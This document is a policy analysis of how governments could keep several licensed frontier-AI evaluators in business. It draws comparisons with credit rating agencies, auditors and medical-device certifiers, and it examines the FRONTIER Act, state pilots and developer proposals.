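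Shared software also makes it easier for evaluators to start up. The AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for running AI tests, in May 2024. An evaluator supplies the tasks, decides which tools the model may use, and chooses how to score the answers. Inspect then runs the test, records each step, and can confine the model to a sealed-off computer to prevent damage. Anyone may copy and change the code. METR built its own software for this purpose but has since moved to Inspect.

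If writing such a program took four engineers two years, it would cost about $3.7 million at AVERI's cost per head. An established evaluator has already spent the money, but a newcomer would have to find it before earning any fees. Free software therefore helps newcomers more than established firms. It also lets officials rerun an evaluator's test without first learning that evaluator's private system.

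Inspect doesn't provide the most expensive things an evaluator needs, and the many ready-made tests for it are all public. A government could go further by building a secret bank of tasks, along with secure premises that any licensed evaluator could rent by the week. In the earlier example with five developers, halving fixed costs raised the number of evaluators that could break even from three to six.

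But six evaluators using the same tasks would share the same blind spots. If the bank had no test for a new kind of cyberattack, all six might approve a model that could carry it out. A government could reduce this risk by lending evaluators the common tasks for routine checks and requiring each to add its own tests. The secret bank would also need very good security, since a single leak would ruin the shared tests for every evaluator.

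### Stricter approval of medical-device certifiers

By contrast, the European Union made it harder to become a certifier of medical devices. Its certifiers, called notified bodies, are mostly private companies that manufacturers choose and pay. National governments approve them, and until the 2010s some governments were fairly undemanding. Then it emerged that a French company had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified the company's quality system.

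European officials began joint inspections of the certifiers in 2013, and their number fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 by 2017. A regulation passed that year made all of them apply again under stricter rules. Only about 20 had approval when the new rules took effect in May 2021. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications for certificates, and the certifiers had issued 1,990. More than 20,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. To keep devices in hospitals, the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, to move to the new rules.

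The number of certifiers has since recovered to about 50, so strict approval caused a long delay but not a permanent shortage. The EU's main mistake was to set a deadline for manufacturers before it knew how many certifiers would be ready. The timetable that Hadfield and Clark propose for AI would be safer if developers had to hire an evaluator only once enough evaluators had licences. Otherwise a government could reach the deadline with one licensed evaluator for five developers, and would have to postpone the law or accept rushed evaluations.

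The old system does not look like a good model either. A manufacturer that disliked one notified body could try another in a country with looser approval, and the implant scandal showed the harm this could cause. The delays are a reason to start early and hire enough officials to assess certifiers, more than a reason to lower the standard.

### Whether easier licences admit weak certifiers

Some evidence suggests that smaller certifiers do worse work. According to Carrier Management (2013), the SEC's 2013 examinations found that one of the three large rating agencies and five smaller ones had failed to follow their own methods. Four of the smaller agencies had also failed to keep their analysts separate from their business staff. In auditing, the FRC still finds a quality gap between the largest firms and the rest.

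American insurance regulators compared private ratings, which an agency shows only to the borrower and selected investors, with the grades of their own analysts. Ratings from smaller agencies were typically about three steps higher than the analysts' grades, and those from larger agencies about two, according to press reports reproduced by ESMA. The smaller agencies may have rated different kinds of investment, but an extra step matters because insurers use these ratings to decide how much capital to hold.

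The rating agency Egan-Jones is the clearest case of a newcomer in trouble with its regulator. In 2013 the SEC revoked its registration for asset-backed and government securities. When Egan-Jones applied to have it restored, the SEC questioned whether its investors' statements were valid and whether it had the money and management to issue ratings with integrity. The SEC rejected the application in August 2026, though the firm keeps its registration for other kinds of rating, according to Egan-Jones.

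This history doesn't prove that governments should keep newcomers out. The SEC lists enforcement orders against nine of the ten agencies registered in 2024, including all three market leaders. Registration also does little to test quality, because the law forbids the SEC to regulate how agencies reach their ratings. SEC staff point out in their report that registration is not a "seal of approval". A licence in a regulatory market is supposed to be one, so an AI regulator would need powers that the SEC lacks.

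It would also need to decide which requirements a small firm can safely skip. Waiving some paperwork probably does little harm, but waiving rules on independence is riskier, as another dispute with Egan-Jones illustrates. The SEC forbids an agency to rate any client that supplied 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. It gave LACE, and later Kroll, temporary exemptions while they were small. In March 2026 it refused one to Egan-Jones, which had received an unusually large order from a single client (Bloomberg Law, *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits*, 2026).

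The same rule would not work for frontier evaluators. A firm that earns all its income from evaluations needs at least 11 clients for each to supply less than 10%, and there may be only five leading developers. Only evaluators with other income, such as consulting firms or nonprofits with donors, could comply. A rule meant to protect independence would therefore exclude specialist start-ups and favour companies that may have other business with developers. A licensing agency could set a higher limit, but it would then need another way to detect lenient reports.

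A regulator could check competence without demanding a long record by testing applicants. For example, it could plant 20 weaknesses in a model and license any evaluator that finds at least 16. If the weaknesses are about equally hard to find and don't depend on one another, an evaluator with a 90% chance of finding each one will pass about 96% of the time, while one with a 60% chance will pass only about 5% of the time. A good team could qualify in its first year. Under a rule like the SEC's, which requires credit rating agencies to have investors who have used their ratings for three years, the same team would have to wait at least that long.

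Such a test measures an evaluator's skill but not its willingness to report bad news, because an evaluator that knows it is sitting an exam has no client to please. The agency could therefore make a newcomer's first licence provisional and have an established evaluator repeat some of its early work without warning, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. That would cost more at first, but it would reveal a lenient newcomer before many developers relied on it. The newcomer would still have to persuade a developer to hire it, and a developer that already has a trusted evaluator working on its models would have little reason to hire another.

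## Measures that send clients and money to smaller firms

A new evaluator can qualify for a licence and still have no clients. Governments have tried to bring work to small certifiers in several ways, from telling companies to consider them to choosing the certifier on the company's behalf. The milder measures had little effect in credit rating or in audits of the largest companies. Stricter ones could guarantee newcomers some work, but they cost more and can put less experienced firms in charge of important checks.

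### Why a licence may bring no clients

The first developer to hire an unknown evaluator takes a risk. Suppose an established evaluator charges $2 million, and the developer sees a 5% chance that customers or officials will reject a newcomer's report, which would delay a model at a cost of $50 million. The expected loss is $2.5 million, so the developer would choose the established evaluator even if the newcomer worked for nothing. If one developer did hire the newcomer and the work was good, the others would learn that the newcomer was competent without taking the risk themselves, so each developer has a reason to wait for another to go first.

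Smaller certifiers in other industries have also struggled to grow. According to the summary on Parltrack, the European Commission reported that registration had helped new rating agencies become serious businesses but that they often stayed small. In Britain, the FRC counted 40 firms that audited public interest entities in 2024, and only 16 of them did more than ten such audits.

### The EU's 10% rule for credit ratings

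The best-known rule of this kind is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013). A company that plans to hire two or more agencies to rate itself or one of its bonds "shall consider appointing" at least one with no more than 10% of the market. Better Regulation's *Article 8d Use of multiple credit rating agencies* gives the wording, which Britain kept after leaving the EU. The duty applies only if the company judges that an available small agency can do the work. A company that hires no small agency must record that decision in writing. ESMA publishes the agencies' market shares every year, and national regulators enforce the rule.

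Companies rarely hired a small agency. About 90% of issuers with ratings from two or more agencies had none from a small one, according to ESMA's *The market for small credit rating agencies in the EU* (2021). The same was true of 98% of the bonds and similar securities with two or more ratings, which were worth about €11 trillion. A company could comply with the law by briefly considering a small agency, rejecting it and writing a note, so these figures don't show that anyone broke the law. National regulators would have had to contact 4,169 issuers to find out how many had written the note.

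The small agencies' combined share of EU revenue was 8% in 2015 and 9% in 2020. It was 9.7% in ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2024) and 8.1% in ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2025). Of the 16 small agencies in the 2025 edition, 13 had lost share since the previous edition, while S&P's share had risen from 47.8% to 50.4%. According to Keogh, who worked for DBRS, Moody's and S&P together had more than 70% of the market in 2012, before the rule, and Fitch had almost 18%. The three now have about 92%, though the comparison is rough because the EU figures no longer include British business. Britain's version of the rule has not produced a more open market either. The three agencies had 91.6% of the British market in 2024, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*.

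ESMA's data suggest that the rule did so little because it covers the part of the market where small agencies are weakest. Small agencies mostly serve local companies that need only one rating, and the rule doesn't apply to those companies. Companies that buy two ratings often sell bonds to international investors and nearly always choose two of the large agencies, which the rule allows.

A rating agency can be widely known and still earn very little. Scope, a German agency, earned 1.2% of the revenue in the 2025 edition, but its ratings covered 33% of the corporate bonds that had at least one rating issued in the EU, and 40% of the government bonds. These coverage figures include unsolicited ratings, for which issuers don't pay.

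ESMA also simulated stricter versions of the rule. It measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. ESMA treats a market above 2,500 as highly concentrated. The table gives the average for mid-2021 across 140 markets, each covering one type of rating in one country.

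| Rule | Average index |
|---|---|
| Companies hiring two agencies must consider a small one (the actual rule) | 3,707 |
| Companies hiring two agencies must hire a small one | 2,231 |
| Every company must hire two agencies, including a small one | 1,586 |

These falls follow almost automatically from the assumptions. Whenever a company had hired only large agencies, the simulation replaced one with a small agency. It also assumed that small agencies could take on tens of thousands of new ratings at once, and it didn't measure whether those ratings would be accurate. The simulation shows how much business a compulsory rule could move to small agencies, but not whether investors would be better off.

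An EU rule already requires issuers of asset-backed securities to get ratings from two agencies, though neither has to be small. DBRS rates about 20% of these securities, compared with about 5% of the bonds of financial institutions. But DBRS is also strong in asset-backed securities in the United States, which has no such rule, so the rule probably isn't the main reason for its larger share.

### Compulsory tendering and rotation of auditors

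Governments can require companies to change certifiers periodically, as the EU and Britain do with auditors. Since 2016, EU rules have generally limited a listed company, bank or insurer to ten years with the same auditor. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or to 24 years if it employs joint auditors. Britain requires its 350 largest listed companies to hold a tender at least every ten years and change auditor at least every 20. The company's audit committee normally has to recommend at least two candidates, and the tender may not exclude firms that earn less than 15% of the country's fees for such audits.

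These rules created many openings, but companies still chose whom to hire. According to the FRC, Britain's 350 largest listed companies switched between the four largest audit firms (the Big Four) 95 times from 2020 to 2024. In 2023 and 2024, none moved from the Big Four to a smaller firm. Only five firms audited any of the 100 largest companies in 2024, one fewer than the year before.

Changing auditors is also expensive. Italy has required it for decades, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied the results in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* New auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year. They charged about 16% less that year but made up for it with higher fees later. The audited accounts were of lower quality in the first three years than in later ones, presumably because the auditors were still learning about the client.

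Rotation may still make auditors more independent, because an auditor that must leave next year has little to gain by pleasing the client. By Strausz's reasoning, however, it also has less future income from that client to lose if investors discover a false report.

For frontier AI, compulsory rotation would mostly move developers among the few evaluators they already trust. A new evaluator might find dangers that the previous one missed, but the developer would bear the switching costs each time. Under a ten-year limit, an evaluator could keep a client through many generations of models before anyone else looked at its work.

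### Joint audits in France

France has required listed companies to have two auditors since the 1960s, and the duty now covers many other corporate groups. The two auditors come from independent firms. They divide the work, review each other's part and both sign the report. Since every large client needs a second firm, smaller firms can win part of a big audit before they can do all of it. This helped the French firm Mazars to grow. But the law doesn't require either auditor to be small, and some of the largest companies hire two of the Big Four.

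French companies seem to pay more for joint audits. André, Broye and colleagues (2016), in *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?*, found higher fees in France than in Britain and Italy, without clear signs of better accounts. The choice of auditors may matter more than their number. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, found fewer signs of inflated profits at companies with one Big Four auditor than at those with none, and the fewest at companies with two. However, this may be partly because companies with honest accounts are more willing to hire the best-known firms.

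Pairing a large firm with a small one can even make an audit worse. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) presents a model in which each auditor is tempted to save money by relying on the other's work. If two evaluators signed a single report on an AI model, each could similarly hope that the other would catch the dangers that are hard to detect. A licensing agency could reduce this temptation by requiring each evaluator to report its own findings before seeing the other's.

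### Britain's plan for shared audits and a cap

In 2019 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed joint audits for most of the 350 largest listed companies, with at least one of the two auditors from outside the Big Four. The CMA would have exempted some of the largest and most complex companies at first, as well as any company that hired a smaller firm as its only auditor.

The government preferred "managed shared audit". One lead auditor would sign the report on the whole group, while a smaller "challenger" firm audited part of the group, such as some of the subsidiaries. This avoids much of the duplication of a joint audit, but the challenger gets less experience of judging a whole company. A new regulator would set the minimum share of the work for challengers, according to ICAS's *Reviewing the UK Government's feedback*. It could also exempt a company if no challenger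 was able or willing to do the work well, according to *Managed shared audit in the FTSE350* by Forvis Mazars, a challenger that would have gained clients.

The UK government's *Audit regime overhaul to help restore trust in big business* said the plan would also give the regulator a reserve power to enforce a market cap if competition did not improve. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, thought shared audits would take years to make a difference and a cap would speed things up considerably. It also saw auditors' legal liability as a big barrier for challengers. *Accounts and Accountability*, from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, called the requirement to appoint a second firm harmful.

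The effect of a cap would depend heavily on whether it limited the Big Four's share of audits or their share of fees. Smaller firms do 13% of the audits of Britain's 350 largest listed companies but earn only 2% of the fees. If a regulator limited the Big Four to 80% of these audits, they would have to give up another 7%, or about 25 companies, and would probably choose the least profitable. If those companies paid what smaller firms' clients pay now, only about 1% of all fees would move to smaller firms. A cap on fees would force the Big Four to give up some of their largest clients, which smaller firms might not be ready to audit.

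Even without a cap, the Big Four have been giving up less attractive work. *Big Four’s AIM exodus accelerates as mid-tier firms seize mandates* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that they deliberately retreated from AIM, London's market for smaller companies, and that mid-sized audit firms took over the clients. This gives the mid-sized firms income and experience, but it doesn't necessarily make them serious rivals for the audits of the largest companies.

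Britain never put shared audits or the cap into practice. In a January 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, the minister responsible, McDougall (2026), said the government would not go ahead with a consultation on its audit reform legislation. He wrote that some of the measures would raise costs for business, that audits had improved since the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, and that parliamentary time was short. He still intended to put the FRC on a proper legal footing at some point. AB magazine's *Government reneges on audit reform* said shared audit had by then "long since faded from discussion".

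Without these measures, smaller firms' progress among the 350 largest listed companies has slowed. The FRC describes their 13% share in 2024 as unchanged from 2023, though a separate count in FRC (2025) shows a rise from 41 companies to 48.

Sending more work to smaller firms quickly could lower the quality of audits. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that, outside the six largest firms, only half of the audits inspected needed no more than limited improvements. The six include two challengers, BDO and Forvis Mazars, so smaller firms can catch up to some extent. They can also lose ground. Grant Thornton gave up large British audits after fines for poor work, and in July 2026 it was trying to return, according to The Irish Times' *Grant Thornton seeks tougher UK regulation* (2026).

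It is hard to tell how much any of these policies cost. The average fee for auditing a public interest entity rose by 27% in 2023 and 7% in 2024, but the FRC lists wages, technology and riskier clients among the possible reasons.

### Letting a public body choose and pay the evaluator

A government could also stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. A public body would keep a list of licensed evaluators, assign one to each developer, and pay it from a levy on all developers. A newcomer on the list would get work without having to persuade a developer to be its first client. The newcomer would also have less reason to be lenient, since the developer it evaluates could neither hire nor dismiss it. Random assignment and payment from a common pool were part of the reform that made pollution auditors in Gujarat report more truthfully.

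England uses a similar system for the accounts of local councils. Nearly all councils let a company called Public Sector Audit Appointments choose their auditor, set the fee and pay the firm. In 2022 the company awarded contracts to six firms. Two of them, Azets and Bishop Fleming, were new to this market and together got about 7% of the work. But total fees rose by about 150%, partly because the previous contracts had paid so little that few firms wanted the work. Auditors had also fallen far behind, finishing only about 1% of the audits for 2022–23 by the deadline. A single buyer can bring in newcomers, but if it sets fees too low it can also drive firms out of the whole market.

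The United States came close to assigning credit rating agencies to issuers. In 2010 the Senate voted to create a board that would choose which agency gave each asset-backed security its first rating. The final law instead required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it.

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a version for AI in a 2025 essay for Tech Policy Press. Each leading developer would pay about 0.05% of its investment in general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at roughly $10–50 million a year for a top company, which they compare to the audit fees of large American companies. If five developers paid, the fund would receive $50–250 million a year, enough to cover the fixed costs of two to 12 frontier evaluators at $20 million each, before the direct cost of the tests.

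An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and move them to a different developer after a set period. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties.

The plan would give newcomers only limited help, because one of its suggested conditions for joining the list is a proven record of red-teaming, which a new evaluator may not have. The fund could judge newcomers by their skill if it used the exam described in the previous section, in which applicants look for weaknesses planted in a model.

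Someone would also have to judge evaluators after they joined the list. When developers choose their own evaluators, they can drop one that does poor work, but also one that is too strict. A fund that overrated an evaluator could send it to every developer. The fund would need staff who could repeat some of the tests, or help from a public laboratory such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Developers shouldn't have the final say on competence, because they might call an evaluator incompetent for finding too many problems.

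The fund would be more independent if the levy were compulsory. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding to paying an evaluator directly, but a developer that paid voluntarily could stop after a critical report. Even a compulsory levy would not give evaluators access to unreleased models. The law would also have to require developers to give that access to whichever evaluator the fund sent, and evaluators would have to accept liability for leaks.

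### Ten contracts under different rules

Suppose ten developers each need one evaluation a year. Three large evaluators and two new ones have licences. Each evaluation costs $2 million, and an evaluator working with a developer for the first time spends another $0.5 million learning how the developer's systems work. Each developer's model has one serious flaw, which a large evaluator has a 90% chance of finding and a new one has a 70% chance of finding. The large evaluators start with four, three and three of the ten contracts.

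The table compares free choice with three other rules and includes two versions of joint evaluation. Work is measured in contracts, so doing 30% of the tests for ten developers counts as three contracts.

| Rule | Work for the two new evaluators | Extra cost in the first year | Flaws found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers choose freely | 0 | None | 9.0 |
| No evaluator may have more than 30% of the contracts | 1 | $0.5 million | 8.8 |
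| Joint evaluation: a new evaluator does 30% of the tests | 3 | $5 million | 8.4 |
| Joint evaluation: a large and a new evaluator each do all the tests | 10 | $25 million | 9.7 |
| Random assignment | 4 on average | $4 million | 8.2 |

The 30% cap moves only one contract to the newcomers, because the three large evaluators can still have nine between them. If a new evaluator needs two contracts a year to cover its fixed costs, both newcomers will close.

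A cap of 20% would give every evaluator exactly two contracts. Four developers would have to change evaluators, at a total cost of $2 million, and the evaluators would find 8.2 flaws on average. But no evaluator would have spare capacity, so a developer could then switch only by swapping places with another. Evaluators could raise their fees, and if one lost its licence, no other could take over its clients unless the government suspended the cap. One advantage of tight caps is that a developer can't easily threaten to leave a strict evaluator.

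When joint evaluators split the tests, the newcomers gain experience with every developer. If they share the work equally, each earns as much as it would from one and a half contracts, which is not enough to cover its fixed costs. The developers must also let ten more teams into their systems. When both evaluators do all the tests, a flaw escapes only if both miss it. The chance of that is 3% if their mistakes are unrelated, but higher if they use similar tests. This version finds the most flaws but more than doubles the cost.

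Random assignment gives each newcomer two contracts on average, but with only ten developers, each newcomer has an 11% chance of getting no contracts in any one draw and a 27% chance of getting only one. The agency can avoid this by giving every evaluator two contracts and using the draw only to decide which developers each evaluator gets. On average, eight of the ten developers would still change evaluators at each draw, which costs $4 million. If the agency held a draw every three years, it would pay this cost less often, but evaluators would have more time to grow close to their clients.

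Evaluators miss more flaws under these rules partly because the newcomers are still learning. If the newcomers become as good as the large firms after a few years, evaluators will find nine flaws out of ten under random assignment, the same as under free choice. Until then, a newcomer may miss a dangerous flaw. The public would bear most of that risk if the flaw concerned biological weapons, so an agency might start newcomers on tests where a missed flaw would do less harm.

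The agency could also combine several of these rules. For example, developers could choose their evaluators for six of the contracts, and the agency could give the other four to the newcomers, two each. For those four, the agency would also pay the developer's previous evaluator to run all the tests separately. The evaluators would then find about 9.3 flaws, and both newcomers would have enough work to survive. The extra cost would be $10 million in the first year, about what one leading developer would pay at the low end of the range in Koivula and Tlaie's plan.

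## What AI laws and bills provide on entry, competition and ownership

Lawmakers have so far paid more attention to licensing evaluators than to keeping several of them in business. The leading American bill would let any number of qualified firms apply for a licence, protect them from most lawsuits, and have a government office report every year on barriers to entry. But neither that bill nor the European Union's AI Act limits an evaluator's market share or requires approval before an evaluator changes owners.

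### Who would have to hire an evaluator under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer than any other national bill to the regulatory market that Hadfield and Clark describe. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026. Office of Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as part of a wider plan that two of the sponsors published in June as a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

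The bill would require only the largest developers to hire a licensed evaluator, called an independent verification organisation (IVO). The duty would apply to developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $5 billion over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, said the bill focuses "only on the handful of companies" at the front of the industry, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The June draft's only financial test was revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A developer that earned $1 billion and spent $2 billion in each of three years would have needed an IVO under the draft but not under the bill.

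The higher threshold leaves IVOs with fewer possible clients. In the earlier example with fixed costs of $20 million, ten developers could support six evaluators but five could support only three. Officials could raise the thresholds further by regulation but could not lower them. More developers will probably cross them anyway as spending on AI grows.

Newcomers might find it easier to enter the market through a second, lighter duty. Every developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside firm each year to check whether it follows its own risk framework. The auditor would have to show that it is competent and has worked with experts in frontier model safety, but it would not need a licence. A start-up founded by a few former safety researchers might qualify, build a record on these audits, and then apply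 for a licence to do the harder work of judging whether the frameworks are good enough.

The July bill also improves the timing of the duty to hire an IVO. The June draft required developers to hire one within a year of enactment, whether or not any existed by then, which is similar to a mistake the European Union made with medical devices. Under the July bill, the duty begins a year after officials license the first IVO with capacity to take a client.

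However, a single licence would start the one-year period for every developer. If no second evaluator qualified within that year, five developers might all have to hire the same one, and each could face a fine of up to $1 million a day for not doing so. That evaluator could charge very high fees, and officials would find it hard to revoke its licence. It would be safer to start the period only when licensed IVOs had enough capacity for all the developers that needed them.

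### What a licence would require

An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its tests, its staff and any subcontractors, how it would get developers to correct faults, and how it would keep its methods up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find that every part of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular dangers could advise on these decisions.

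The FRONTIER Act is more open than the SEC's rules for credit rating agencies because it sets no limit on the number of licences and doesn't require a long track record. But the Under Secretary would write the detailed rules and could add similar hurdles. The main test is also vague. A plan has to ensure that the expected benefits of the models an IVO assesses outweigh their catastrophic risks, and nobody yet knows how to measure either precisely. Whether an applicant gets a licence could therefore depend almost entirely on how strict the official is.

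The July bill would make it easier for specialists to take part. Under the June draft, an applicant's plan had to be adequate for every category of catastrophic risk, so an evaluator that tested only for biological weapons could not have got a licence. The July bill drops that wording and lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists if the IVO remains responsible for the whole assessment.

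Subcontracting could allow more evaluators to survive. Suppose a full-service evaluator spends $8 million of its $20 million in fixed costs on general work and $4 million on tests for each of three hazards. If five developers together pay $60 million a year above direct costs, they can support three such evaluators. If one specialist per hazard did the tests for all evaluators, the specialists would cost $12 million in total, leaving $48 million, enough for six general evaluators. All six would share the same specialists' blind spots, though. Two specialists per hazard would leave enough for only four general evaluators, but they could choose between testers.

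The same arrangement would give large evaluators a new reason to buy small ones. An IVO that bought the only good tester of biological hazards could stop rival IVOs from using that tester, and they might then be unable to carry out the plans their licences depend on. The bill does not require the tester to keep serving other IVOs after such a purchase.

### Lower costs for new evaluators

The bill would largely free licensed IVOs from the open-ended liability that Fathom believes discourages entry. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its legal obligations would be protected even from those claims.

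The immunity should make insurance much cheaper, but it also gives evaluators less reason to be careful. The insurance plan that AI Frontiers published relies on the opposite incentive. The immunity may also help small firms less than large ones. It clearly covers licensed IVOs and clearly excludes the unlicensed auditors who check whether developers follow their frameworks. Subcontractors would have to meet the same obligations as the IVO that hired them, but the wording leaves some doubt about whether they would share the IVO's immunity. A specialist with a few million dollars in revenue could not easily bear that risk.

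The bill would also give an evaluator hired by a developer a legal right of access to models. The developer would have to provide unredacted records and timely access to staff and systems, and the evaluator's report would have to describe any important limits. An evaluator would therefore depend less on a developer's goodwill to do its work properly, but it would still need to please the developer enough to be hired. A newcomer without a client would have no right of access.

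Two other changes since June should encourage investment. The draft would have charged evaluators fees to apply for and renew a licence, and its rules on IVOs would have expired after three years. Developers might not have hired anyone until the end of the first year, leaving only two years of guaranteed demand. An evaluator with sunk costs of $15 million would then have needed to recover $7.5 million a year. The July bill has no such fees and no expiry date, although a later Congress could still repeal it.

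### Independence and changes of ownership

Developers would choose and pay their own IVOs. The FRONTIER Act leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who would have to require IVOs to report their sources of funding and revenue and to check their own staff and leaders for conflicts. For the unlicensed audits, the bill itself forbids payment that depends on the result. It also bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other.

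That last rule leaves a gap because it would stop a developer from using an auditor it owned, but wouldn't stop that auditor from working for the developer's competitors. The competitors might object to sharing their secrets with an auditor their rival owns, as Scale AI's customers did after Meta's investment.

Much would depend on how the Under Secretary defined independence from the AI industry. A strict rule might exclude Accenture and Deloitte because of their dealings with Anthropic, and perhaps even METR because of its free computing credits. That would leave very few evaluators with enough staff. A loose rule would admit more firms, including some with a lot to lose by offending a developer.

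Each IVO would have to report at least every six months. Its report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not hide a bad report by changing evaluators before officials saw it. The developer could still change evaluators afterwards, and other evaluators would notice. Officials could also order an extra assessment to check an earlier one. The bill doesn't require a different evaluator to do this, but if one did, the check would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

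The bill has no rule on mergers and no procedure for approving a new owner. The closest provision would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence on finding that a "material change" had compromised its independence from the AI industry. This would almost certainly apply if a leading developer bought an IVO, but probably not if one IVO bought another, because the merged firm could be just as independent of developers as before.

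Revoking an evaluator's licence after a sale is also a worse remedy than blocking the sale in advance. Suppose there are three IVOs and a developer buys one of them. Revoking the licence protects the public from biased reports but leaves two evaluators, whereas blocking the sale would have kept three. The prospect of losing the licence might deter a buyer that wanted it, but would not deter one that wanted the engineers, as Beacon did when it bought Haize Labs.

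Other grounds for revocation could make evaluators improve even without much competition. An IVO would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. It would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to correct it adequately. The June draft lacked that exception, so an evaluator could have lost its licence because a client ignored its advice. As in the credit rating industry, though, these threats are believable only if other firms could take over the work.

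### Who would watch the market

The bill would require GAO, the congressional office that studied the accounting mergers, to report on the market every year. The report would cover the number of licensed IVOs, whether they could meet demand, any barriers to entry or other obstacles to a competitive market, and any threats to the IVOs' independence. The June draft's section on IVOs had no such requirement.

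GAO could use these reports to warn Congress that the market was becoming too concentrated, but it could not order anyone to act. The bill calls for recommendations on protecting independence but not on competition. The first report would be due within a year of enactment. By then the Under Secretary might have licensed only one or two firms, and developers would probably not yet have to hire them. The reports would be more useful if IVOs had to tell GAO about their fees, lost clients and changes of ownership.

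The bill would also stop states from placing new duties on developers in this field. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. A single national system would help evaluators, especially small ones, because they would not have to satisfy several states. But states could no longer try different compulsory schemes and compare the results.

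### Connecticut, Virginia and California

Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 authorising a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, AI Frontiers reports. Companies may choose whether to have their products certified. A certificate would help them in court but would not fully protect them from liability.

A limit of five would make little difference in frontier evaluation, which may not support that many firms. It could matter much more for AI applications. In the earlier example, clients pay $20 million a year above direct costs, which could support 20 evaluators. If the state approved only five, each would take in $4 million a year above direct costs and keep $3 million of it as excess profit. A better evaluator that applied sixth would have to wait for a place or buy one of the five.

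At the discount factor of 0.8 used earlier, future profits of $3 million a year are worth $12 million today. A newcomer might pay about that much for the right to enter, so the limit would encourage buy-outs. A merger between two approved firms could also leave only four choices unless the state filled the empty place.

The limit does have some advantages. Officials can watch five evaluators more closely than 20, and by Strausz's reasoning, large profits help keep them honest. Five could also be enough at first, since few companies may volunteer. But if the scheme becomes permanent, the state should remove the limit or reopen some places to competition every few years.

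Virginia has been more cautious. In April 2026 it ordered a state commission to study the IVO model, so it has not yet decided how many evaluators to allow or who may own them.

California's Senate Bill 813 failed in the 2026 session. It would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they met standards set by a private organisation accredited by the state's attorney general. Fathom supported the bill, and AI Frontiers expects similar proposals to return. This protection would have created demand for certificates without forcing anyone to buy one. But developers would have wanted the protection even if their customers did not value the certificate, so they would have had a reason to pick the least demanding certifier.

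### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for outside evaluation around the start of June 2026, and Fathom compares them. Anthropic wants governments to license evaluators and set the safety outcomes that developers must reach. It also calls for pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Under its plan, the government could block or deter the release of a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks.

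Pooled funding could pay for new evaluators as well as evaluations. A tenth of the $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest in its work with Accenture would be $20 million a year, enough to cover the fixed costs of one more frontier evaluator in the earlier example. But a pooled fund would not stop ratings shopping if developers still chose which evaluators it paid.

OpenAI's plan would let each developer hire its own auditor. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set the method for these audits but not the level of safety developers must reach, and the government could only advise on what to do about the findings. Fathom considers this the weakest of the plans because it lacks licences and the conflict-of-interest rules that would come with them.

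OpenAI's plan would make it legally easier for new evaluators to enter the market. They would need no licence, and an official method would save them from inventing their own. But developers would probably still hire firms they knew. Evaluators would also have less reason to invest in better methods if everyone had to use the official one, and without licences the government would have no simple way to remove an evaluator that did poor work.

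The FRONTIER Act includes the licences that Anthropic wants, but developers would choose and pay their evaluators, much as OpenAI proposes.

### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires private certification for only some AI systems. Most developers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, may assess their own work. Private certifiers called notified bodies, like those that certify medical devices, must examine some biometric systems and AI built into certain products that already need outside approval. A public authority examines biometric systems used by the police or immigration authorities.

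The Act sets no limit on the number of notified bodies. A firm applies in one country and, once approved, can work throughout the Union. This saves a newcomer from making 27 applications, but it could let weak certifiers apply in the least demanding country, as happened with medical devices.

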